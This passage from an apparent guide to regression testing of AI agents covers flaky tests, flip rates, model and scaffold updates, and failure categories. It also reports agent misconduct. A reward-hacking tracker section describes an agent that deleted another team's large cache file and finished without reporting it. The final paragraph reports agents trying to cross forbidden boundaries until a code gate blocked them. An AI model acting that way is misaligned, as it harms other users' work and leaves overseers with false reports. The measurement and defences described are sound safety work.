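*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness and about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. At that rate, a project with 1,000 tests would see about 15 random failures each time it ran them all. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases in which a passing test started to fail. Engineers sometimes dismissed real failures as flaky, and they added flaky tests about as fast as they fixed them.

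According to a later post on Google's testing blog, larger tests were more likely to be flaky. This suggests that end-to-end agent tests, which involve a model, several tools and often a database, are likely to be flaky too.

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, studied 201 code changes that appeared to fix flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. They identified the cause in 161 cases. The three most common causes could all affect an agent test too:

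| Cause | Cases | How it could affect the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| The test doesn't wait properly for another process | 74 | The grader reads the payment records before the refund has gone through |
| Parallel processes interfere with each other | 32 | Two tool calls change the same order at once |
| The result depends on which tests ran earlier | 19 | An earlier trial left a refund in the database |

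Only four cases came from the use of random numbers. In an agent test, the model's own randomness is often the main cause.

Flaky tests can reveal faults in ordinary software as well. In 24% of the flaky-test fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, developers changed the program under test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug. The researchers therefore advise against simply deleting or disabling flaky tests.

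### Checking a test before adding it

In *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) found that 75% of 245 flaky tests were already flaky when developers added them. Checking every new or edited test would have caught 85%, while the other 15% became flaky because of changes elsewhere. These figures leave out almost two thirds of the flaky tests the researchers had found, because they could no longer build or run those tests on the version of the code in which developers had added them.

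Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs each new or edited test 15 times by default. The shop could similarly run its refund test several times, using a fixed script that looks up the order and refunds $25 as the reference solution. The script doesn't involve a model, so any failure must come from the test or its environment. The shop should repeat this check occasionally, because the surrounding services can change even if the test doesn't.

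### Why reruns and quarantine hide agent failures

Engineers often deal with a flaky test by running it again. Google lets its engineers mark a test as flaky so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. These reruns delay the discovery of real faults. If a code change breaks a 15-minute test, engineers find out only after 45 minutes.

Microsoft has used a more elaborate system called Flakes, which Lam, Muşlu and colleagues describe in *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (2020). The company's build system retries a failing test once by default. If the retry passes, the build continues and Flakes files a bug report. By default, Flakes also suppresses further failures of that test for 30 days. From May to August 2019, it suppressed over 218,000 failures in six projects.

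Rules like these work if a real fault makes the test fail every time. They hide faults that occur only some of the time:

| How often the agent gets the refund wrong | Chance of passing with one retry | Chance of passing when only three failures in a row count |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 36% | 49% |

An agent that gets four refunds out of five wrong would still pass about half the time under Google's rule.

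Quarantine has a similar problem. Google has a tool that monitors flakiness and automatically stops a very flaky test from blocking releases. Micco warns that this could mask a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of parallel events. With an agent, a test may become flakier because the agent has become less reliable, and quarantine would then stop the test from blocking that agent's release.

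Developers should discard and repeat a trial only if the infrastructure clearly failed, for example if the sandbox didn't start. A failed tool call is not always a good reason to discard a trial, because the agent may have to handle such errors in real use.

### Measuring how flaky a test is

Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) argues that every real test is flaky to some extent, so engineers should ask how flaky it is. The company's statistical model gives each test two probabilities. The probability of a bad state, p_b, is the chance that the code or its surroundings are in a state that makes the test fail. The flakiness score, p_f, is the chance that the test fails when it could have passed.

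If the system retries a failing test once, and a test in a bad state fails both times, the possible results have these probabilities:

passes at once: (1 − p_b)(1 − p_f)

fails, then passes: (1 − p_b) × p_f × (1 − p_f)

fails twice: p_b + (1 − p_b) × p_f²

Facebook estimates p_b and p_f from a test's recent results, which takes a fraction of a second per test and needs no extra runs. The model can distinguish a broken test from a flaky one. If a configuration change makes a reliable test fail every time for a while, the test's flakiness score stays close to zero.

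The mathematics works for agents, but the score means something different. If the shop's environment is always sound, the refund test has a p_b of 0 and a p_f of 15%. It passes on the first run 85% of the time, fails and then passes 12.75% of the time, and fails both runs 2.25% of the time. Facebook would treat the 15% as a weakness in the test, but for the shop it is the agent's failure rate, which the developers are trying to reduce. Estimating p_b is still useful for detecting outages and broken environments.

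Facebook also measures how much flakiness comes from the testing software itself by running the simplest possible test in each test framework. This flakiness is well below 1% for unit tests but reaches 10% for some end-to-end frameworks. Engineers stop trying to repair a test when its flakiness score gets close to this minimum. The shop can find its own minimum by running the reference solution repeatedly. If that solution fails in 2% of runs, the developers can't expect the agent to pass more than about 98%, however good the prompt is.

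### Choosing which tests to run after a change

Running every test after every change is slow, so engineers try to run only the relevant ones. A safe selection method finds every test that an edit could affect by tracing dependencies between parts of the program (*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, 2026). Microsoft's build system does this for whole modules, skipping the tests in modules that a change doesn't affect.

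Other methods estimate which tests are likely to fail. Facebook's *predictive test selection* learns from many past code changes and test results. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) uses the locations of a test and a changed file in the project's folders to estimate how closely the two are related.

Safe selection still works for some parts of an agent. If the shop's developers change only the code inside the refund tool, the change can affect only tests in which the agent calls that tool. The developers can identify those tests from old trajectories, but they need several trajectories per test because the agent may call the tool in only some runs.

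A change to the tool's description, however, could affect the model's answer to a question about delivery times, because the model receives the description along with the prompt in every conversation. An edit to the main prompt or a change of model could also affect that answer. Folder structure doesn't help either, because one prompt file may affect every test.

A team could instead train a model on its agent's past test results, but the team would need results from many changes and a way to tell real regressions from random failures. A model trained on single runs would mostly learn which tests are unreliable.

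### CASPER: testing a sample from each group

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose a compromise for changes that could affect anything. Developers run a few cases from each group of similar ones, then use the results to decide which groups to examine first. The researchers tried this with mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The method works as follows:

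1. Developers run every case on the old version. CASPER calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour from the trajectories, such as the share of steps spent on testing.
2. A search algorithm sorts the cases into groups, called slices, in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly got the same result. In the study, a slice had between 5 and 19 cases.
3. After a change, developers run one to four cases from each slice on the new version.
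4. A classifier trained on other changes predicts whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. It uses the change in the failure rate and the share of the slice that developers ran.
5. CASPER puts the slices it expects to be worse at the top of the list. Within each category, it ranks first the slices where the agent's behaviour points to the largest change in its chance of success.

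Muse and colleagues tested two changes of model and two changes of prompt. They scored each ranking by how early the slices that had got worse appeared in it, and compared it with a random order:

| Change | Issues solved before and after | Slices that got worse | Improvement over random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% to 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% to 46% |
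| Prompt: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% to 49% |
| Prompt: tool calls replace text commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% to 44% |

The ranges cover samples of one to four cases per slice. Larger samples usually gave a better ranking, but sampling four cases from each slice takes 208 or 240 runs, almost half the suite, before the developers have a ranking. Random order is also an easy baseline to beat, and the study reports the best of 12 versions of the method for each change. A fairer comparison would be with a simple ranking of the slices by how many of their sampled cases had started to fail.

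In the third row, more than half the slices were counted as worse after a small edit, mainly to how the agent submits its work. Chance alone could make a slice count as worse, because the researchers included any rise in failure rate between one run of the old version and one run of the new. Suppose a slice has ten cases that all passed the first time, and each has a 5% chance of failing when repeated. Even with no change to the agent, there is a 40% chance that at least one case will fail and the slice will count as worse.

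CASPER makes this more likely by grouping cases that happened to pass into the same slices. The researchers set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't remove all variation. They don't report rerunning the old version to see how many slices would get worse by chance. The overall drop of 5.8 points is also within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between runs of the same agent.

The idea of sampling from groups is still useful. The shop could group its tests by type of request, such as partial returns, cancellations and delivery questions. After a prompt edit, it could run a few tests from each group, and then run the whole group if more of its trials fail than usual. It should run the tests for its most serious incidents every time, and the full suite before a release.

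### Removing redundant tests

Engineers also shrink test suites permanently, which is called test suite minimisation. A common approach is to keep the smallest set of tests that runs the same code as the full suite. For an agent, this could remove tests that are still needed. In one of the shop's tests, the customer returns only the scarf, and in another she returns both items. Both tests use the same two tools and run the same code, so this approach would discard one of them, although each catches a mistake that the other misses.

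Bhardwaj proposes measuring an agent's test coverage by the tools it uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets and the models it runs on. These measures would tell more tests apart than code coverage does, but tests that look alike on all of them could still catch different mistakes.

### Fixes that don't work

Developers can easily believe they have fixed an intermittent failure when they haven't. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues looked at 1,040 flaky tests that the Microsoft system had recorded as fixed. Only four needed a second fix, in each case because the first had been inadequate, but the developers of those four tests said they could rarely reproduce such failures. They often guessed at a fix and waited to see whether the failure came back.

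The researchers also had trouble reproducing the failures. They ran 637 flaky tests 500 times each, on the code versions where Flakes had detected flakiness. Only 119 of the tests both passed and failed.

Lam and colleagues then examined five fixes in which developers had made a test wait longer for another process. In four of them, the test never failed in 100 runs, even when the researchers cut the wait to a tenth or less of the developers' value. They conclude that the longer waits had no effect on how often these tests failed.

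This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Among the failures the researchers reproduced, the median failure rate was 0.2% in one project and 0.6% in another, so the longer waits could have prevented failures too rare to show up in 100 runs. The experiment does show that neither the developers nor the researchers had good evidence about whether these fixes worked.

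Agent failures are often easier to measure because they are more frequent, and a failure rate of 15% is much easier to measure than one of 0.2%.

A fix can make a failure rarer without removing its cause. Luo and colleagues describe a test in the database HBase that waited two seconds for a server and failed if the server was slower. A longer wait would have made failures less common, but HBase's developers removed the flakiness completely by making the test wait until the server responded, for up to three minutes. For the shop, telling the agent to refund only the returned items is like lengthening the wait. Having the refund tool calculate the amount from the item number is more like waiting for the server, because the model can no longer enter the order total. The agent could still pick the wrong item, so its developers would need to test for that too.

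### Breaking the agent on purpose

A test suite that always passes may be too weak to detect problems. Mutation testing can reveal this weakness by introducing deliberate faults, called mutants, into the software. A test "kills" a mutant if it detects the fault, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Chawla and Koul made mutants of ordinary tool code, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on things that aren't code. Bhardwaj therefore proposes mutants of the prompt, the tools, the model and the context, which is the text the model can see when it makes a decision. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

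| Part | Mutant | Test that should fail more often |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete the instruction about partial returns | The customer returns only the scarf |
| Tools | Remove item prices from the lookup tool's results | The customer returns only the scarf |
| Model | Use a smaller model | Any test that needs careful reasoning |
| Context | Drop the oldest messages from long conversations | The customer names the item early in a long conversation |

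In ordinary software, one failed test is usually enough to detect a mutant. With an agent, developers have to compare pass rates, which takes many more runs. Detecting a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 15% takes about 75 runs of each version, so trying 20 mutants on one test would take 1,500 runs, plus 75 of the unchanged agent.

A few realistic mutants are a sensible start, and the shop already has some in its own history, because undoing an old fix brings back a fault that really happened. If the developers undo the refund fix and the scarf test still passes, the test may have stopped working, or the fix may be unnecessary with a newer model. They can read some of the trajectories to find out which.

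Bhardwaj includes mutation testing among the checks that can run on existing recordings at no extra cost. This can't work for mutated prompts, which need live runs, but recordings are useful for testing graders. The developers can change a $25 refund to $26 in a saved copy of the payment records and check that the grader rejects it. It isn't yet clear how well an agent's mutation score predicts whether its tests will catch real regressions, since Bhardwaj's reported experiments didn't include deliberate regressions.

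Bhardwaj also adapts metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related inputs when developers don't know the right answer in advance. For example, the shop could take a real order with complicated discounts and list its items in a different sequence. The agent should refund the same amount for the scarf either way. If the amounts often differ, something is wrong, even if nobody has worked out the correct refund. Both amounts could still be wrong when they match.

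### Who looks after the tests

Facebook gives each test a declared owner, either a person or a team. If the test's flakiness score starts to rise, the system sends the owner a ticket. If the test gets much worse or the owner doesn't fix it in time, Facebook stops running it on code changes that might affect it. This is usually a strong incentive for teams to fix their tests, because they rely on them to stop other people from breaking their features.

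The same policy would be risky for an agent. If a colleague's prompt edit made wrong refunds more common, the team that owns the refund test would get a ticket for a problem it didn't cause. If that team responded slowly, the test would stop running while the agent was still making the mistake. It would be better to notify both the test's owner and the person who last changed the agent, and to keep running the test until someone finds the cause.

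Microsoft's 30-day limit on suppression is worth copying for faults in the test environment, because it prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent by accident. Grouping related failures also helps. Flakes puts tests with similar error messages in one bug report, so one underlying fault doesn't produce dozens of reports.

Tests also need attention when the product changes:

| Situation | What the owner should do |
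|---|---|
| The shop drops a feature | Retire its tests and record the reason |
| The refund policy changes | Work out the new correct result and update the grader |
| A tool's interface changes and old recordings no longer fit | Record the tool results again, and check the expected result against the policy |
| Two tests have the same purpose and catch the same mutants | Merge them, unless each represents a separate serious incident |
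| The reference solution starts to fail | Suspend the test for a fixed period and repair it or its environment |
| The reference solution passes but the agent fails more often | Keep the test running and investigate the agent |

Deleting a test is the quickest way to stop it from failing. Developers did this in 5% of the Microsoft fixes examined in detail. Some deletions were temporary, and for others the developers said the product no longer supported the feature. If a team requires a written reason for every deletion, later developers can check whether that reason still holds.

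## Tracking fixes and new failures across versions

After fixing the scarf refund, the shop's developers replace the cancellation tool and then switch to a newer model. Either change could bring back the refund error or break something else. To find out, they have to run the same tests on each version and compare results case by case, because a higher average score can hide new failures.

### What counts as a version

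A version of an agent is one combination of everything that can change its behaviour: the model, its reasoning effort (a setting for how much it reasons before acting), the prompts, the tools, the scaffold code and the environment. A change to any of these creates a new version, even if the developers haven't edited their own code.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, lists the scaffold release and reasoning effort for each model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code 2.1.32 at high effort. An agent that searches a company's documents needs a longer record of versions and settings. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that teams run a fixed regression suite, which includes past failures, after any change to the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. *RAGFlip*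 (2026) studies the queries that start to fail when a team replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model.

Scaffolds change especially quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* counted an average of 12.4 releases a week for OpenAI's Codex and 18 for OpenCode, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Some of these tools update themselves, so a team that builds on one should pin the release it uses and record the release number with every test result.

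The date of each run is also worth saving. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a safety test the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but a single result per day can't rule out ordinary variation.

### Test cases by version

The shop can keep its results in a table with a row for each test case and a column for each version. Here each number is the passes in 20 trials, and a case meets the shop's standard only if all 20 pass:

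| Test case | Version 1 | Version 2: new refund instruction | Version 3: new cancellation tool | Version 4: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer returns only the scarf | 17 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Customer returns both items | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Customer cancels one of two items | 12 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Customer asks about delivery | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Three rates summarise each new column:

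fix rate = cases that failed in the old version and pass in the new one / cases that failed in the old version

negative flip rate = cases that passed in the old version and fail in the new one / cases that passed in the old version

recurrence rate = previously fixed cases that fail in the new version / all previously fixed cases

In version 4, the delivery question, the only case that failed in version 3, passes again, so the fix rate is 100%. The scarf case, one of the three that passed in version 3, now fails, so the negative flip rate is 33%. The developers had previously fixed two cases, the scarf and the cancellation, so the recurrence rate is 50%. A separate recurrence rate is useful because it shows when old fixes have stopped working. Here, the new model may follow the refund instruction less reliably than the old one did.

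A test that the team wrote for version 3 has no results for versions 1 and 2, so when comparing two versions, the rates should include only cases that both versions ran and the same grader scored. If the developers correct a grader, they have to regrade the saved results before comparing them with new ones.

### A gain of 8 that hides 12 new failures

Suppose the shop's suite grows to 200 cases. The old version passes 160 and the new one passes 168:

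| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 148 | 12 |
| Old version failed | 20 | 20 |

The new version fixes 20 of the 40 old failures, a fix rate of 50%. It also breaks 12 of the 160 cases that used to pass, a negative flip rate of 7.5%. Some researchers divide by all 200 cases instead, which would give 6%, so a team should say which denominator it uses. A paired test on the 20 fixes and 12 new failures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the net gain of 8 passing cases could easily be luck.

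The 12 new failures could also be due to luck. If an agent passes each of 200 cases 90% of the time, and a team runs every case twice without changing anything, the chance that a case passes and then fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The team should therefore expect about 18 apparent negative flips and about 18 apparent fixes. Those fixes would make up about 90% of the roughly 20 failures in the first run.

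The number of flips depends on how consistent the agent is. If case i has a steady pass rate of p_i, the expected number of negative flips from chance alone is:

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

An agent that always passes 180 cases and always fails the other 20 also averages 90%, but none of its results would flip between runs. Developers can measure their own agent's background flip rate by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

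To separate real changes from noise, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but while 306 questions improved by more than the study's noise threshold, 254 got worse. The threshold is too low for questions that a model gets right about half the time, because an unchanged model would cross it on roughly half of them. But most of the changes were far too large for this to explain, with a median shift of nine answers in ten.

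Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with single runs at temperature zero for an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change in the repeated runs. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that did change reliably in the repeated runs. The repeated runs used a higher temperature, which may account for some of the mismatch.

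### Research on model updates

Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues extended the work to language models the same year. Much of the later work is on preventing flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% by training an adapter that makes a new model more compatible with the old one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) continues this work on image classifiers. A team that uses a provider's model usually can't retrain it this way, so it has to find the flips by testing.

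Predicting which cases will break would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer often helped. No signal worked best everywhere. The old model's low confidence was also a poor predictor of which code cases would break, so a team can't assume that only its difficult cases are at risk.

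*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared code written by old and new models. It generated ten answers to each task, ran unit tests, automatically checked for problems such as duplicated code, and measured speed and memory use. Moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o reduced incorrect answers by about 4 per 100 on short algorithm problems. On more realistic tasks, incorrect answers rose by about 12 per 100, and answers with missing imports or declarations rose by about 52 per 100.

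The study also found that GPT-4o-mini's code was significantly slower than GPT-4o's on 80% of the algorithm problems, which it reports as an 80% regression in execution time. On the realistic tasks, GPT-4o-mini's code was faster more often than it was slower. The models are old now, but checking several properties separately is still useful. However, ReCatcher's correctness score is the difference between two averages, so equal numbers of fixes and new failures would cancel out.

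Coding agents also improve unevenly across versions. *TensorBench* (2026) measured the share of an agent's patches that broke previously passing tests. It rose from 28.1% with Codex 5.3 to 36.7% with Codex 5.4, then fell to 23.6% with Codex 5.5. The overall pass rate rose with both updates, so a team that tracked only the pass rate would have missed that Codex 5.4 broke existing code more often.

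### Public tracking of one failure category

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does something similar for safety problems. The company runs new models on the same private tests and publishes the results. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

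Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the drop is probably a real improvement. But a newer model can still cheat more than an older one. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than Opus 5.

Keeping the scenarios private makes it harder for developers to train models on them. It also prevents outsiders from checking each scenario, although Faisal reports that results are available for each model and environment. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker could help the shop choose a model, but the shop would still have to test that model with its own prompt and tools.

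### Separating the model from the scaffold

If developers change the model and the scaffold together, they can't tell which one caused a new failure. They can find out by testing all four combinations of old and new. The scaffold's effect may differ between models, and the difference is called an interaction:

interaction = (scaffold's effect with the new model) − (scaffold's effect with the old model)

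On CORE-Bench, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10, an interaction of about 46 points. A team that tested the new scaffold only with the old model would have rejected it. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of software upgrades, likewise found that GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's own Codex than in OpenCode.

Testing every combination of model and scaffold release isn't always possible. *Permission Denied* (2026) pinned Claude Code at release 2.1.206, but that release couldn't run Claude Opus 5, so it tested Opus 5 on release 2.1.220 and kept the other Claude models on the older one. The comparison between Opus 5 and those models therefore includes any effect of the newer scaffold. Running one older model on both releases would have shown how large that effect was, with fewer runs than retesting all the older models.

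*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* ran 35 releases of Qwen Code twice on each of 50 software issues, for a total of 3,500 runs. Every run used the same model, hosted on the researchers' own server, to isolate the effect of changes to the scaffold. Later releases didn't solve significantly more issues, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With only 50 issues, small differences between neighbouring releases are weak evidence of a real change.

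Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. Each release contained many changes, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests where to test most carefully.

### Release gates, gradual rollout and rollback

A release gate is a set of conditions that a version has to meet before customers use it. The 12 new failures shouldn't automatically block the shop's release, since some may be noise. The developers can run each of those cases 20 more times on each version, 480 runs in total, and judge each case by the new results alone.

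They would still miss many small regressions. A case that has slipped from 100% to 85% will usually pass a single run and so not be among the 12. Tests for serious incidents therefore need repeated trials on every version, and the gate should block any release with a confirmed recurrence, however many other cases it fixes. The gate can also limit cost and time, which would catch a release that needs twice as many tokens for the same work.

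In a gradual rollout, the shop gives the new version to a small, random share of customers while the rest keep the old one. Both versions then run under the same provider changes and handle the same mix of requests. If the shop handles 1,000 partial returns a month and sends 5% to the new version, that version will handle only 50 a month. At that rate, the 299 runs needed to look for a failure that occurs 1% of the time would take about six months. With half the customers on the new version, they would take about 18 days. A small rollout is good for finding common failures and outages, but it can't replace tests for rare failures.

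The developers should decide in advance which results would make them roll back to the old version. Rolling back should restore the whole combination of model, prompt, tools and scaffold. The developers also have to correct any wrong payments, because a rollback won't undo them.

A rollback also causes failures. In the 200-case example, it would break the 20 cases that the new version fixed, out of 168 that now pass. That is a negative flip rate of 11.9%, compared with 7.5% for the upgrade. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) similarly found that, for models that judge search results, returning to the older model after a successful upgrade could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had.

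The shop could instead send only partial returns to the old version. This simple rule, based on a confirmed failure, is safer than the automatic form Sheng and Lu tried, which sent the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain. It was 1.8 points on 164 coding tasks, or about three tasks, and they had chosen the warning signal after seeing the results.

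### The Claude Code postmortem of April 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
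| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable on most tasks, but the company misjudged how users would feel about the trade-off. Users said the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

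The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour of inactivity, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, Claude Code deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing its saved copy of the conversation, which probably used up customers' usage limits faster.

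This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

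The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. The line limited the model's text to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions.

During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. It used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations or trials it ran, so it is hard to judge whether the drop was due to chance, but seeing it in both models makes that less likely. Such a small effect is easy to miss. If the pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, a team comparing independent runs would need about 3,200 trials of each version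 to detect the drop 90% of the time.

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Records of which changes applied to each session would have let its engineers compare affected sessions with unaffected ones.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites outside evidence from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, after less research and reasoning. Her finding is consistent with Anthropic's account, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The article also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results and then changed the system prompt without telling anyone. The results therefore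 no longer described the version customers were using.

Anthropic announced several new controls:

- More employees will use the same build as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
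- Any change that might make the agent less capable will have a soak period (a trial run before wide release), a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- The automated code reviewer will be able to see more repositories.

The broader evaluations address the third change most directly. Restricting the instruction to Opus 4.7 wouldn't have been enough, because that model's score fell too. The deletion bug needs a more specific test, since even a larger set of ordinary coding tasks might never include a session left idle for an hour. A test could move a simulated clock forward, resume the session for several turns, and check that each request after the first still includes the reasoning from the turns since the pause. If the test used prepared responses instead of the model, it would give the same result every time and could run after every code change.

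## Using failure categories to change prompts, tools and scaffold code

Several of the shop's test failures may have the same cause. A failure category is a group of failures that share a cause or mechanism, so the developers might be able to address them all with one change instead of repairing each failing test separately.

### From single failures to a category

Suppose the developers group a month of failed conversations by symptom. The "wrong refund" group would contain runs where the agent refunded the order total, runs where it ignored a discount, and runs where the lookup tool timed out. No single change would fix all three. If the developers group by cause instead, refunds of the order total belong with mistaken cancellations of whole orders, because in both cases the agent applies a request about one item to the whole order.

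One failed run may be an accident, so it is weak evidence of a failure category. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes HarnessFix, which diagnoses failed runs and repairs the scaffold. It merges diagnoses from different tasks only if they involve the same part of the scaffold and the same root cause. Grouping can greatly shorten the list of repairs. *AgentGuard* (2026) turned findings from 461 failed runs of coding agents into 15 guardrails, each a set of instructions for avoiding a kind of mistake.

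The developers then count the cases in each category and estimate what each case costs. For the shop, a month might look like this:

| Category | Cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies a request about one item to the whole order | 150 refunds at $60, 40 cancellations at $30 | $10,200 |
| Agent ignores a discount | 80 refunds at $2.50 | $200 |
| Agent shows one customer's address to another | 1 | Harm that money can't undo |

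The developers should fix the address leak first, even though it happened only once, and then the whole-order mistakes. They should take their counts from payment records or a random sample of runs, because overpaid customers rarely complain.

### Choosing the layer to repair

Chen and colleagues divide the scaffold into seven layers, each with typical flaws and repairs:

| Layer | Typical flaw | Possible repair |
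|---|---|---|
| Execution environment | State leaks from one run into the next | Restore a snapshot before each run |
| Tools | A tool accepts bad arguments or returns unhelpful errors | Restrict the arguments and explain the errors |
| Context and memory | The model doesn't see a key fact, or sees an old one | Keep the fact in the prompt and repair the summaries |
| Control of steps | The agent repeats a failing action or stops too early | Limit retries and require a check before it stops |
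| Logging | The trajectory leaves out errors or changes of state | Record them |
| Verification | A check accepts a result that never took effect | Compare the actual state with the expected one |
| Permissions | The agent can take risky actions without approval | Remove permissions or require approval |

To study how often developers work on these layers, they also collected about 57,780 development records, such as issues, code changes and release notes, from 30 popular open-source agents. A language model sorted the records, and people checked samples of its work. The model classed 45.3% of the records as related to the scaffold, and every project had some of these records. In 29 of the 30 projects, the researchers found flaws in step control, tools and logging.

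The 45.3% is a share of development work, not of failures. One bug can produce an issue, a proposed change and a release note, and the study doesn't count failures that came from the model. The study still shows that a team that only edits its prompt will miss many faults.

Developers can choose which layer to change by checking what information the model had when it made the mistake. In the bad refund runs, the model had the information it needed, because the lookup tool had returned the price of each item as well as the total. The refund tool accepted whatever amount the model entered. If the lookup tool had returned only the total, an instruction to refund the item's price would not have helped.

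### Four repairs for the wrong refund

| Repair | What it guarantees | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction: "Refund only the items the customer is returning" | Nothing, though it may make the right refund more likely | Behaviour in other conversations, because the model reads the line every time |
| Narrower tool schema: the refund tool takes an item number and calculates the amount | The model can't enter an amount | Refunds that match no item, such as for late delivery |
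| Hard limit in code: the refund tool rejects a total above the price of the returned items | Refunds through this tool never exceed the limit | Legitimate exceptions, and runs in which the agent gives up after a rejection |
| Check before finishing: the scaffold compares payments with returned items | The agent can't close the case while they disagree | Runs in which the agent gets stuck repeating the check |

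Experiments with coding agents support treating a prompt instruction as advice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a file of rules on four agents. The file lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third and changed the others' scores by less than 2.5 points. The study also placed a gate in code at several boundaries that agents were not supposed to cross. Agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five. Five attempts are too few to show how well the gate would hold against an agent that kept trying to get past it, but unlike the file, the gate doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

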